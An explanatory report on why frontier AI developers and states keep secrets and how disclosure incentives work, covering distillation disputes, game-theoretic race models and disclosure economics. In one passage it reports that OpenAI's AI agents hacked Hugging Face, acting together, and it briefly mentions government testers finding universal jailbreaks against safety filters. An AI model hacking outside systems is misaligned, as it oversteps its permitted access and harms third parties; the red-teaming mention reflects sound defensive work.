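# How rival AI developers and states could be given reasons to be open, and what has worked before

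## What AI developers and governments keep secret, and why

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among their Chinese competitors. Each knows things about its own systems that outsiders cannot observe, such as how an unreleased model performs or how often its safeguards fail. Governments hold comparable secrets about military uses of AI. Transparency means giving others true information of this sort, and a disclosure is a single act of transparency, whether voluntary or required by law. Competition gives companies and states reasons to withhold this information. Proposals for changing these incentives range from public rankings of companies to inspections between hostile states.

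A company can release a model and still disclose little about its practices. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by the researchers behind a yearly index of AI companies, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish weights but still count as quite opaque.

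### Kinds of information and their audiences

Six main kinds of information are at issue: what a model can do, how it scored on tests for danger, what safety practices apply to it, how much computing power (compute) went into training it, how the developer uses it internally, and what has gone wrong. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, how customers use the models and what effect that use has. The average transparency score fell that year from 58 to 40 out of 100. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in 2024 but gave none in 2025.

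Disclosure of internal use has become pressing because developers now have their own models write code and run experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what share of their internal computing goes to the models that do this work, how long those models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

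A developer can disclose information to the public, a regulator, a rival or an outside evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its internal evidence). In practice, a developer cannot tell the public something without also telling its rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from published papers and risk reports, since private exchange between them is socially and legally awkward. A confidential channel lets a developer inform a regulator, defender or evaluator without informing the public or its rivals. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a scheme in which details of current and planned training runs would go only to governments, while evidence about risks, incidents and safeguards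 would also go to other developers and independent experts. They concede that the two categories are hard to separate. For example, an advanced technique for making a model behave as intended is a safeguard, but it also makes the model better.

How much an AI developer keeps secret can depend on the audience. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR training metrics, unreleased models' scores, forecasts and interviews with staff, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). METR could state its main conclusions in its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence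 METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers have to take that reason on trust because they can't judge it without the redacted material.

The private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed in substance as well as detail. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher; METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have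 had little reason to suspect that the judgement was so close.

The case for secrecy is simpler for weak points in safeguards, because publishing them before they are fixed would give attackers instructions. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

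### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that disclosure can erode a developer's commercial lead. Economists call this kind of harm a "proprietary cost". *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) traces the term to work by Verrecchia in 1983 and illustrates it with a drinks maker whose list of ingredients gives away the recipe. A frontier developer's comparable secrets include how it divides its compute and when it begins a new training run, which a rival would like to know months before the product appears. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. A rival may also do damage without copying anything, by speeding up because the news suggests it is behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this response, known as pursuit, even when the news is a safety warning.

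Lawsuits and regulation give developers another reason for secrecy. Anthropic's description of the data behind its Claude 4 models, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, begins with "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" and then lists broad categories of source. The company has also paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. Legal risk may explain why the description is so general, since a detailed list of sources would help the next plaintiff, but this is an inference. Despite the legal risk, IBM gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, the only one of the thirteen companies that Stanford HAI describes to do so.

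Embarrassment is harder to separate from legal risk. A company that reports letting its models work for days with little human review invites public criticism and questions from regulators, and Charnock and colleagues admit that summarising or redacting cannot fully remove this risk. Some developers accept it after an incident. OpenAI let outside researchers spend six days on site investigating how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers then published an account (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026).

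Companies and governments also keep secrets for reasons of national security. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) singles out the risk that joint research on testing whether a model can help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon could leak sensitive information to a partner. This is one form of the transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove a claim may also reveal secrets that an adversary can use. Military use is a further concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reporters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The reporters learned this from the researchers' own descriptions of their methods, which gives such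 institutions a reason to write less in future.

### Imitation: distillation and the accusations of September 2026

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a rival imitate that model without stealing any files. A developer sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions, keeps the answers that look useful, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. The student gains selected skills at lower cost, but not all of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs serious computing power.

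Distillation is not illegal and is common around the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking such terms on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hid the source of the requests, and extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers.

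The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the scale, the evasion and the targeting of restricted capabilities. Some of their details are imprecise. They date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

China rejected the charge the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to self-reliance, and the ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, pointed out that some American firms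 had disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The Reuters review of more than 300 documents shows that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but not how much of the progress it accounts for.

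Keeping a model's design secret does not stop distillation, because distillers train their models on the answers that paying customers see. A developer can still limit who gets access and how much of the model's reasoning it shows. The NSA, CISA and FBI have also advised companies to alter responses subtly when they suspect a distiller, and to share evidence of distillation campaigns with other companies and cloud platforms. Fear of one set of rivals can therefore be a reason to disclose more to another.

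### The choice as a sum of benefits and costs

A simple account puts these reasons on one scale. A party discloses when

**B + L + P > R + E**

where B is the benefit of being believed, L the value of what the party learns in return, P the expected penalty for hiding, R the loss to rivals, and E the legal and political exposure. R covers the lost lead and imitation and, for a state, lost military advantage. E covers lawsuits, new regulation and embarrassment. P is the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of the penalty, which may be a fine or a damaged reputation.

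The account roughly resembles formal models in economics. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, a party's choice depends on the difference between the costs of disclosing and the costs of concealing. That model assumes that parties can hide evidence but cannot lie, which is not true of AI developers. A developer's claim about its own safety may be false or, as Cotra complains of most current claims, too vague to test. B therefore depends on how far the audience believes the developer. Verification, which means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party that made it, raises B for an honest party. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million lacks such verification. The US agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, and outsiders have no agreed way to settle the matter.

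Suppose a developer finds that its models have sharply sped up its research and must decide whether to publish the fact. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. If customers and officials fully believed the claim, their goodwill would be worth 40, but they think it is only 50 per cent likely to be true, so B is 20. The reports other companies would publish in return are worth 5. The fine for concealment is 100 and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, so P is 10. Publishing would cost the developer 40 in ground gained by rivals and 15 in legal and political exposure.

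| Invented case | B | L | P | R | E | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish; 10% chance of discovery if silent | 20 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 35 < 55: stay silent |
| Publish; 40% chance of discovery if silent | 20 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 65 > 55: disclose |
| Tell only a regulator; 10% chance of discovery | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 > 25: disclose |

The second row changes only the chance of discovery, and the decision reverses once that chance passes 30 per cent. The third row keeps the fine and the chance of discovery the same but reduces the loss to rivals by changing who is told. It somewhat overstates B, because customers who never hear the news cannot reward it, but the developer would still report as long as B fell by less than 10. An evaluator who removed all doubt about the original public claim would raise B to 40 and make the two sides equal at 55.

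Each proposed mechanism works mainly on one or two of these terms.

| Mechanism | Main term | How it changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Public rankings | B | Customers and investors can compare companies and reward the more open ones |
| Joint pledges | L | Each party discloses on the understanding that the others will |
| Disclosure laws | P | Silence becomes an offence with a price |
| Confidential reporting | R and E | The information reaches a regulator without reaching rivals or the press |
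| Protection for insiders | P | Employees can speak, so concealment is likelier to come out |
| Outside evaluators | B and R | Someone independent confirms a claim without publishing the details behind it |
| Inspection between states | B and P | Promises become credible and cheating becomes riskier |
| Incident notices | L | A party that gives warnings can expect to get them |
| Conditions on trade and technology | B and P | Openness brings access to markets or chips, and secrecy forfeits it |

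Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute safety information receive any, a clear case of acting on L. How strongly the rule encourages a developer to contribute depends on how much the others know. A developer far ahead of the field has the most to report but may have the least to learn, so the rule gives it only a weak incentive.

Changing one term can also change another. Inspectors need access to make a promise credible, and that access can raise R by exposing secrets. A heavier fine raises P, but it can also make a company reluctant to run the test that would produce the embarrassing result. The sum counts only the disclosing party's gains and losses, so harm to bystanders enters it only through penalties, public pressure or the party's own conscience. The party can therefore have reason to withhold information that would protect many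 people, or to disclose information that sets off pursuit by rivals.

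## Does learning about a rival slow a race or speed it up?

R, the loss to rivals, depends on how rivals respond to the news. A rival that learns it is behind may give up, carry on as planned or speed up, perhaps by doing less safety work. Researchers have studied this mostly with game theory. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their possible choices and the value of each outcome to each player. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The models give different answers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a rival learns and whether it can still react.

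### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. The report models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

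A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If e, the enmity between teams, is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters. Ability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can overtake by cutting corners when μ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing, so the cut adds εse/μ to the team's expected payoff. It also subtracts ε/n, because it raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

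If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level s rises with that capability: s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. A strong team will probably win without the risks a weak team has to take.

If every team knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its chance of building a working AI is then also just under s − Δ, and that is its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader with more safety than this gives the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the top two teams are tied, they take no precautions.

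For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which is why Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. But that conclusion has limits, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the third row. With e at 0.5, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two only when μ exceeds 5/3. The comparison between the last two columns matters more for disclosure policy, because a developer that tests its models already has a fair idea of its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by arguing that, in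 2013, nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

### Rivals far apart and rivals close together

In that model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose safety levels as before, with the same payoffs, but a better score now only makes victory likelier. The leader's chance of winning is

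**1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's "decisiveness". With m = 1, a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time; with m = 6, it wins 95 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of the older one.

Public knowledge can now make states either safer or more reckless. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting safety and the leader has little to fear, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a worked example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

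The older finding therefore still holds in part. At every value of m, states that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is decisive and capabilities vary widely enough, and the more hostile the rivals, the less variation it takes. This is because the danger under public knowledge comes from a close race, whose probability shrinks in proportion to 1/μ, while the danger under private knowledge comes from a weak winner. A weak winner requires both states to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/μ².

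Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its 40. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite within four months.

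These cases, chosen to illustrate the theory, fit it loosely. They mostly show faster work and higher spending, whereas the model is about safety precautions. The missile case also fits poorly because Washington thought it was far behind and raced anyway. The paper responds that the Soviet lead was only an estimate, never public knowledge.

Laboratory evidence is closer to the choice in the model between safe and unsafe work. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those ahead. Participants chose it frequently even when the private risk was set to its highest level. This agrees with the limiting case of a fully decisive race, in which the laggard takes only 1 − e times the leader's precautions. The experiment does not show whether a very large gap would make the laggard more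 cautious.

### A safety warning as news of progress

A developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. The announcement alerted defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. A week later OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

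Ding uses the episode as motivation and does not call it proof. OpenAI's programme had been running since February, and no public record shows whether Anthropic's warning changed its timetable. Anthropic also published benchmark results alongside the warning, so competitors learned about the model's performance directly as well as by inference. Giving defenders wider access is also different from rushing to build a more capable model. A separate episode is better evidence that rivals respond to news of progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours were about mathematics and included no safety warning.

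The model isolates what a rival infers from a warning or from silence. A developer privately learns whether its tests have found a danger, whether its research is advanced, and what a warning would cost to prepare. If there is a danger, it can publish proof as a warning or stay silent; otherwise it has nothing to publish. Defenders act on any warning. A single rival sees only whether a warning appeared, then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

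| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the tests find a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that the developer is advanced if there is a danger | 0.7 |
| q′ | Chance that it is advanced if there is no danger | 0.1 |
| v₁, v₀ | Rival's gain from accelerating if the developer is advanced, or is not | 10, 0 |
| c | Rival's ordinary cost of accelerating | 3 |
| h | Added risk cost of accelerating once the danger is confirmed | 3 |
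| K₁, K₀ | Developer's loss from pursuit if it is advanced, or is not | 3, 1 |
| b | Developer's benefit from warning, including any reward | 4 |
| k | Cost of preparing the warning | Anywhere from 0 to 12, equally likely |

With no news at all, accelerating is worth −1.4 to the rival, so it keeps to its plan. A warning changes this in two ways. It confirms the danger, which makes haste more costly, and it raises the odds that the developer is advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. Let y be the rival's estimate, after a warning, of the chance that the developer is advanced. Accelerating then pays when

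**y·v₁ + (1 − y)·v₀ − c − h > 0**, which is the same as **y > u**, where **u = (c + h − v₀) / (v₁ − v₀)**.

In the example, u is 0.6 and q is 0.7. If developers published every danger they found, y would equal q and the rival would always accelerate. Voluntary warnings are weaker evidence of progress, because advanced developers lose more from pursuit and so keep quiet more often. A developer warns only when its cost k is below b − Kx, where x is the chance of pursuit after a warning and K is K₁ or K₀, whichever applies.

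The rival cannot settle on always pursuing. If it did, 8 per cent of advanced developers with a danger to report would warn, against 25 per cent of the others. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced developers, too few to make pursuit worthwhile. Nor can it settle on never pursuing, because both kinds of developer would then warn equally often and y would return to 0.7. The balance lies where y is exactly u:

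**x = b / b†**, where **b† = K₁ + (1 − q)·u·(K₁ − K₀) / (q − u)**.

Here b† is 6.6, so x is 4/6.6, or 61 per cent. The formula holds when q exceeds u and b is below b†. If b is above b†, the rival always pursues, and if q is no greater than u, the rival never does.

Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders. It cuts the accident probability by 2 percentage points, compared with 3 for a public warning, so the developer's benefit falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced developer therefore gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids an expected loss of 3x, where x is the probability that the rival pursues after a public warning. The developer is indifferent between the two when x = 0.25/3, or about 8 per cent. If pursuit were any likelier, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer be worth pursuing. If it were less likely, none would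 use the channel, and public warnings would again reveal enough progress to provoke the rival.

| Result in the example | Public warnings only, b = 4 | Public warnings only, b = 7 | b = 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers reporting a danger they found | 18% | 33% | 31% (about a third of them confidentially) |
| Other developers reporting a danger they found | 28% | 50% | 33% |
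| Chance that a public warner is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Pursuit after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The middle column shows that too large a reward brings out more warnings, but the rival pursues every one of them. Pursuit adds 4 percentage points to the accident probability when the danger is real, so a public warning reduces risk only while x stays below 75 per cent, which means b below 4.95. Risk is lowest at b = 2.475. The developer's own interest in avoiding an accident supplies 0.75, which leaves 1.725 for the reward. With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in this model, because the developer shares in any accident and would warn only if the protection outweighed the danger from pursuit.

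A regulator who checked only the quality and origin of published warnings could easily miss the damage from an over-generous reward, because neither would change. When the reward b is below 6.6, raising it increases pursuit but leaves the share of warnings from advanced developers at 60 per cent.

The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real risks. The accident probability without any warnings is 3.6 per cent, so even the confidential channel removes only a small part of it. Ding also assumes that the channel never leaks, whereas a real reporting scheme could.

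### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

In the models discussed so far, the rival reacts at most once. In a race that lasts for years, each side has many chances to respond. A company that slows down can then benefit from being watched, because it wants its rivals to notice and follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused.

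*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but technology that already exists adds no further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the disaster rate. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and prefer to stop too.

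This reasoning is weaker if a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped. In one example, the disaster rate is 1 per period, so disaster would come after one period on average. In multiples of its current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop and 1.18 if both race forever, while a firm that stops gets 0.74 if its rival never notices. Stopping first is therefore better than racing only if the rival is likely to notice soon enough, which in this example means an average delay of under 15 periods. With a longer delay, racing until disaster becomes a possible equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop also remain. A delay of 15 periods is so much longer than the average time to disaster that it is close to no detection at all. The example therefore supports some monitoring over none, but gives little reason to think that monitoring must be fast.

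Faster detection can do harm when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If detection takes more than 2.3 periods on average, the two can still agree to stop on the same date. If it is faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and the agreement fails. Once the average delay falls below about 0.56 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so the race does end. In this example the problem arises only when each firm puts the chance of a rational rival between roughly 7 and 12 per cent, so it qualifies the case for monitoring but does not reverse it.

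In practice, firms can slow down and speed up again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. The firms are "pacing" when both advance at rate g. But rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can speed up in secret during the lag between development and deployment. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag.

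How much the lag matters depends on how dangerous racing is. In an example where g = 0.5, a firm gains 2 from its own progress and loses 1 from its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, racing is so rewarding that no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. At 0.9, the formula allows pacing only if the lag is no more than about 0.61 time units. At 1 or above, pacing is possible at any lag, because racing alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Openness about internal models therefore affects whether pacing is possible only when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, and nobody knows whether real AI development falls within that range. Even there, openness doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

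Ding also cites *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) among models that take as given how well rivals can observe each other. In Ding's model, the developer decides what its rival will see.

The two lines of work conflict less than they first appear to because they study different situations. Armstrong and colleagues study teams that learn how able their rivals are before making one final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can see whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and can respond if it is not.

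### How far the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one winner takes the whole prize. AI companies can earn a good deal from second place, which has an effect like that of lower enmity. In the first table, with μ = 1 and public knowledge, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. But a losing company may also run dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, both states in their model invested less in safety, because each state's precautions now partly benefited its rival.

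Most of the models have two players, and adding more usually raises the chance of disaster. In the older formulas, with e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises that chance from 42 to 67 per cent under public knowledge, and from zero to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Private knowledge is an exception if capability varies widely, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their case for stopping extends to any number of firms, since each can watch the others stop in turn. Their argument would fail if even one firm could not be observed.

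Ding assumes that warnings are true and that the rival believes them. When those assumptions fail, a warning can backfire. Khrushchev meant his boast to make the United States back down, but it provoked a build-up. Altman's remark about marketing suggests that a rival may also dismiss the danger but still take the warning as a sign of progress. In the numerical example, this means setting h to zero, which lowers the threshold u from 0.6 to 0.3. The rival then pursues every public warning, up from 61 per cent. With the confidential channel, pursuit would still be only 8 per cent. Independent confirmation of a danger can therefore restrain a rival as well as alert defenders.

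Ding's result also depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If it could not, v₁ would be lower than v₀ and news of the developer's progress would discourage the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a wide gap makes a race less intense. A developer may not know whether its rival can catch up, since it cannot see the rival's unreleased models. Distillation probably lets rivals catch up in more cases.

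### Safety practices and capabilities

News of precautions affects a rival differently from news of capability. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that loses still gets 1 − e times the chance that the winner's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. Unless enmity is total, the safer a team believes the winner to be, the less it has to lose by coming second. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a related result from another model, in which one company's convincing commitment to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

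Openness about precautions can still backfire between close rivals. A leader whose safety level is above Δ/e gives the runner-up a reason to try to overtake, and publishing that level shows the runner-up how little it would need to cut its own safety to succeed. Some facts about safety practice also reveal capability. For example, a developer that reports how little of its models' code people review also tells rivals how much those models can do unaided.

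Companies that want to slow down together also cannot keep all capability information to themselves, because each needs to know that the other is not racing in secret, but they may not need much detail. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm keeps to the slower pace as long as everything it observes is consistent with its rival doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the lag before rivals learn of internal progress. If both firms know they started level, the evaluator might only have to report whether each has kept to the pace, without publishing its scores or methods. A report that one firm had gone faster would start the race, and in the model the threat of that race holds both firms to the slower pace.

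## Public rankings and the pressure of customers, investors and lenders

A public ranking is meant to raise B, the benefit of being believed. Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, suggest that a market might not need the ranking, because buyers can learn from a company's silence.

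### Why silence should give a firm away

Suppose three firms sell products that look alike but would be worth $110, $40 and $30 to a buyer who knew their quality. Buyers know these three values but not which product has which. A firm can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all three stay silent, buyers pay the average, $60, so the best firm proves its quality and charges $110. Buyers then offer the two silent firms only $35, the average of the remaining values, so the $40 firm proves its quality too. The last firm gains nothing from silence, because buyers can work out that its product is worth $30. Economists call this process unravelling.

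The pressure to disclose depends on buyers asking why a firm is silent. Suppose half of them don't, and pay $60 for anything whose quality is unstated. The middle firm then gets $60 from those buyers and $35 from the others by staying silent, an average of $47.50, which is more than the $40 it would get by disclosing, so only the best firm discloses. Alan Mathios found something similar among salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the United States required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings already carried them, while the unlabelled ones varied widely in fat. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to print their fat content, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings.

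The cost of proof can also stop the process. If proof costs $12, the middle firm would keep only $28 after disclosing, less than the worst firm gets. When disclosure helps rivals, the best firm may be the one that stays silent. Suppose that proving its quality shows competitors how to copy its product, which loses it $60. It would be left with $50, less than the $60 it gets when all three firms are silent, so the two weaker firms can go on sharing its reputation. Frontier AI is probably closest to this case, since a developer with a real lead has the most to lose if rivals catch up.

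Buyers must also know that a firm has something to disclose. Wan and colleagues found that only four of thirteen AI companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the same time. An outsider cannot tell which of the other nine had bad results and which had none. A ranking can help inattentive buyers by giving firms that disclose nothing a visibly low score, but it does not protect a firm's secrets from its rivals.

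### Restaurants, factories and government bonds

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, based on health inspections, to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effect in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) by comparing cities within the county that made display compulsory at different times. Inspection scores went up. Sales rose by about 6 per cent at restaurants with an A, hardly changed at those with a B and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

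The last figure made the study famous, but it has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Other counties in the region showed the same apparent effect without changing their grading. This critique concerns illness, not sales, so customers probably did respond to the cards, but nobody has shown that the cards reduced illness. Inspectors may also respond to grades, by marking generously. Ho reported in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A.

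Investors responded to the US Toxics Release Inventory. A 1986 law requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, relative to the market. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

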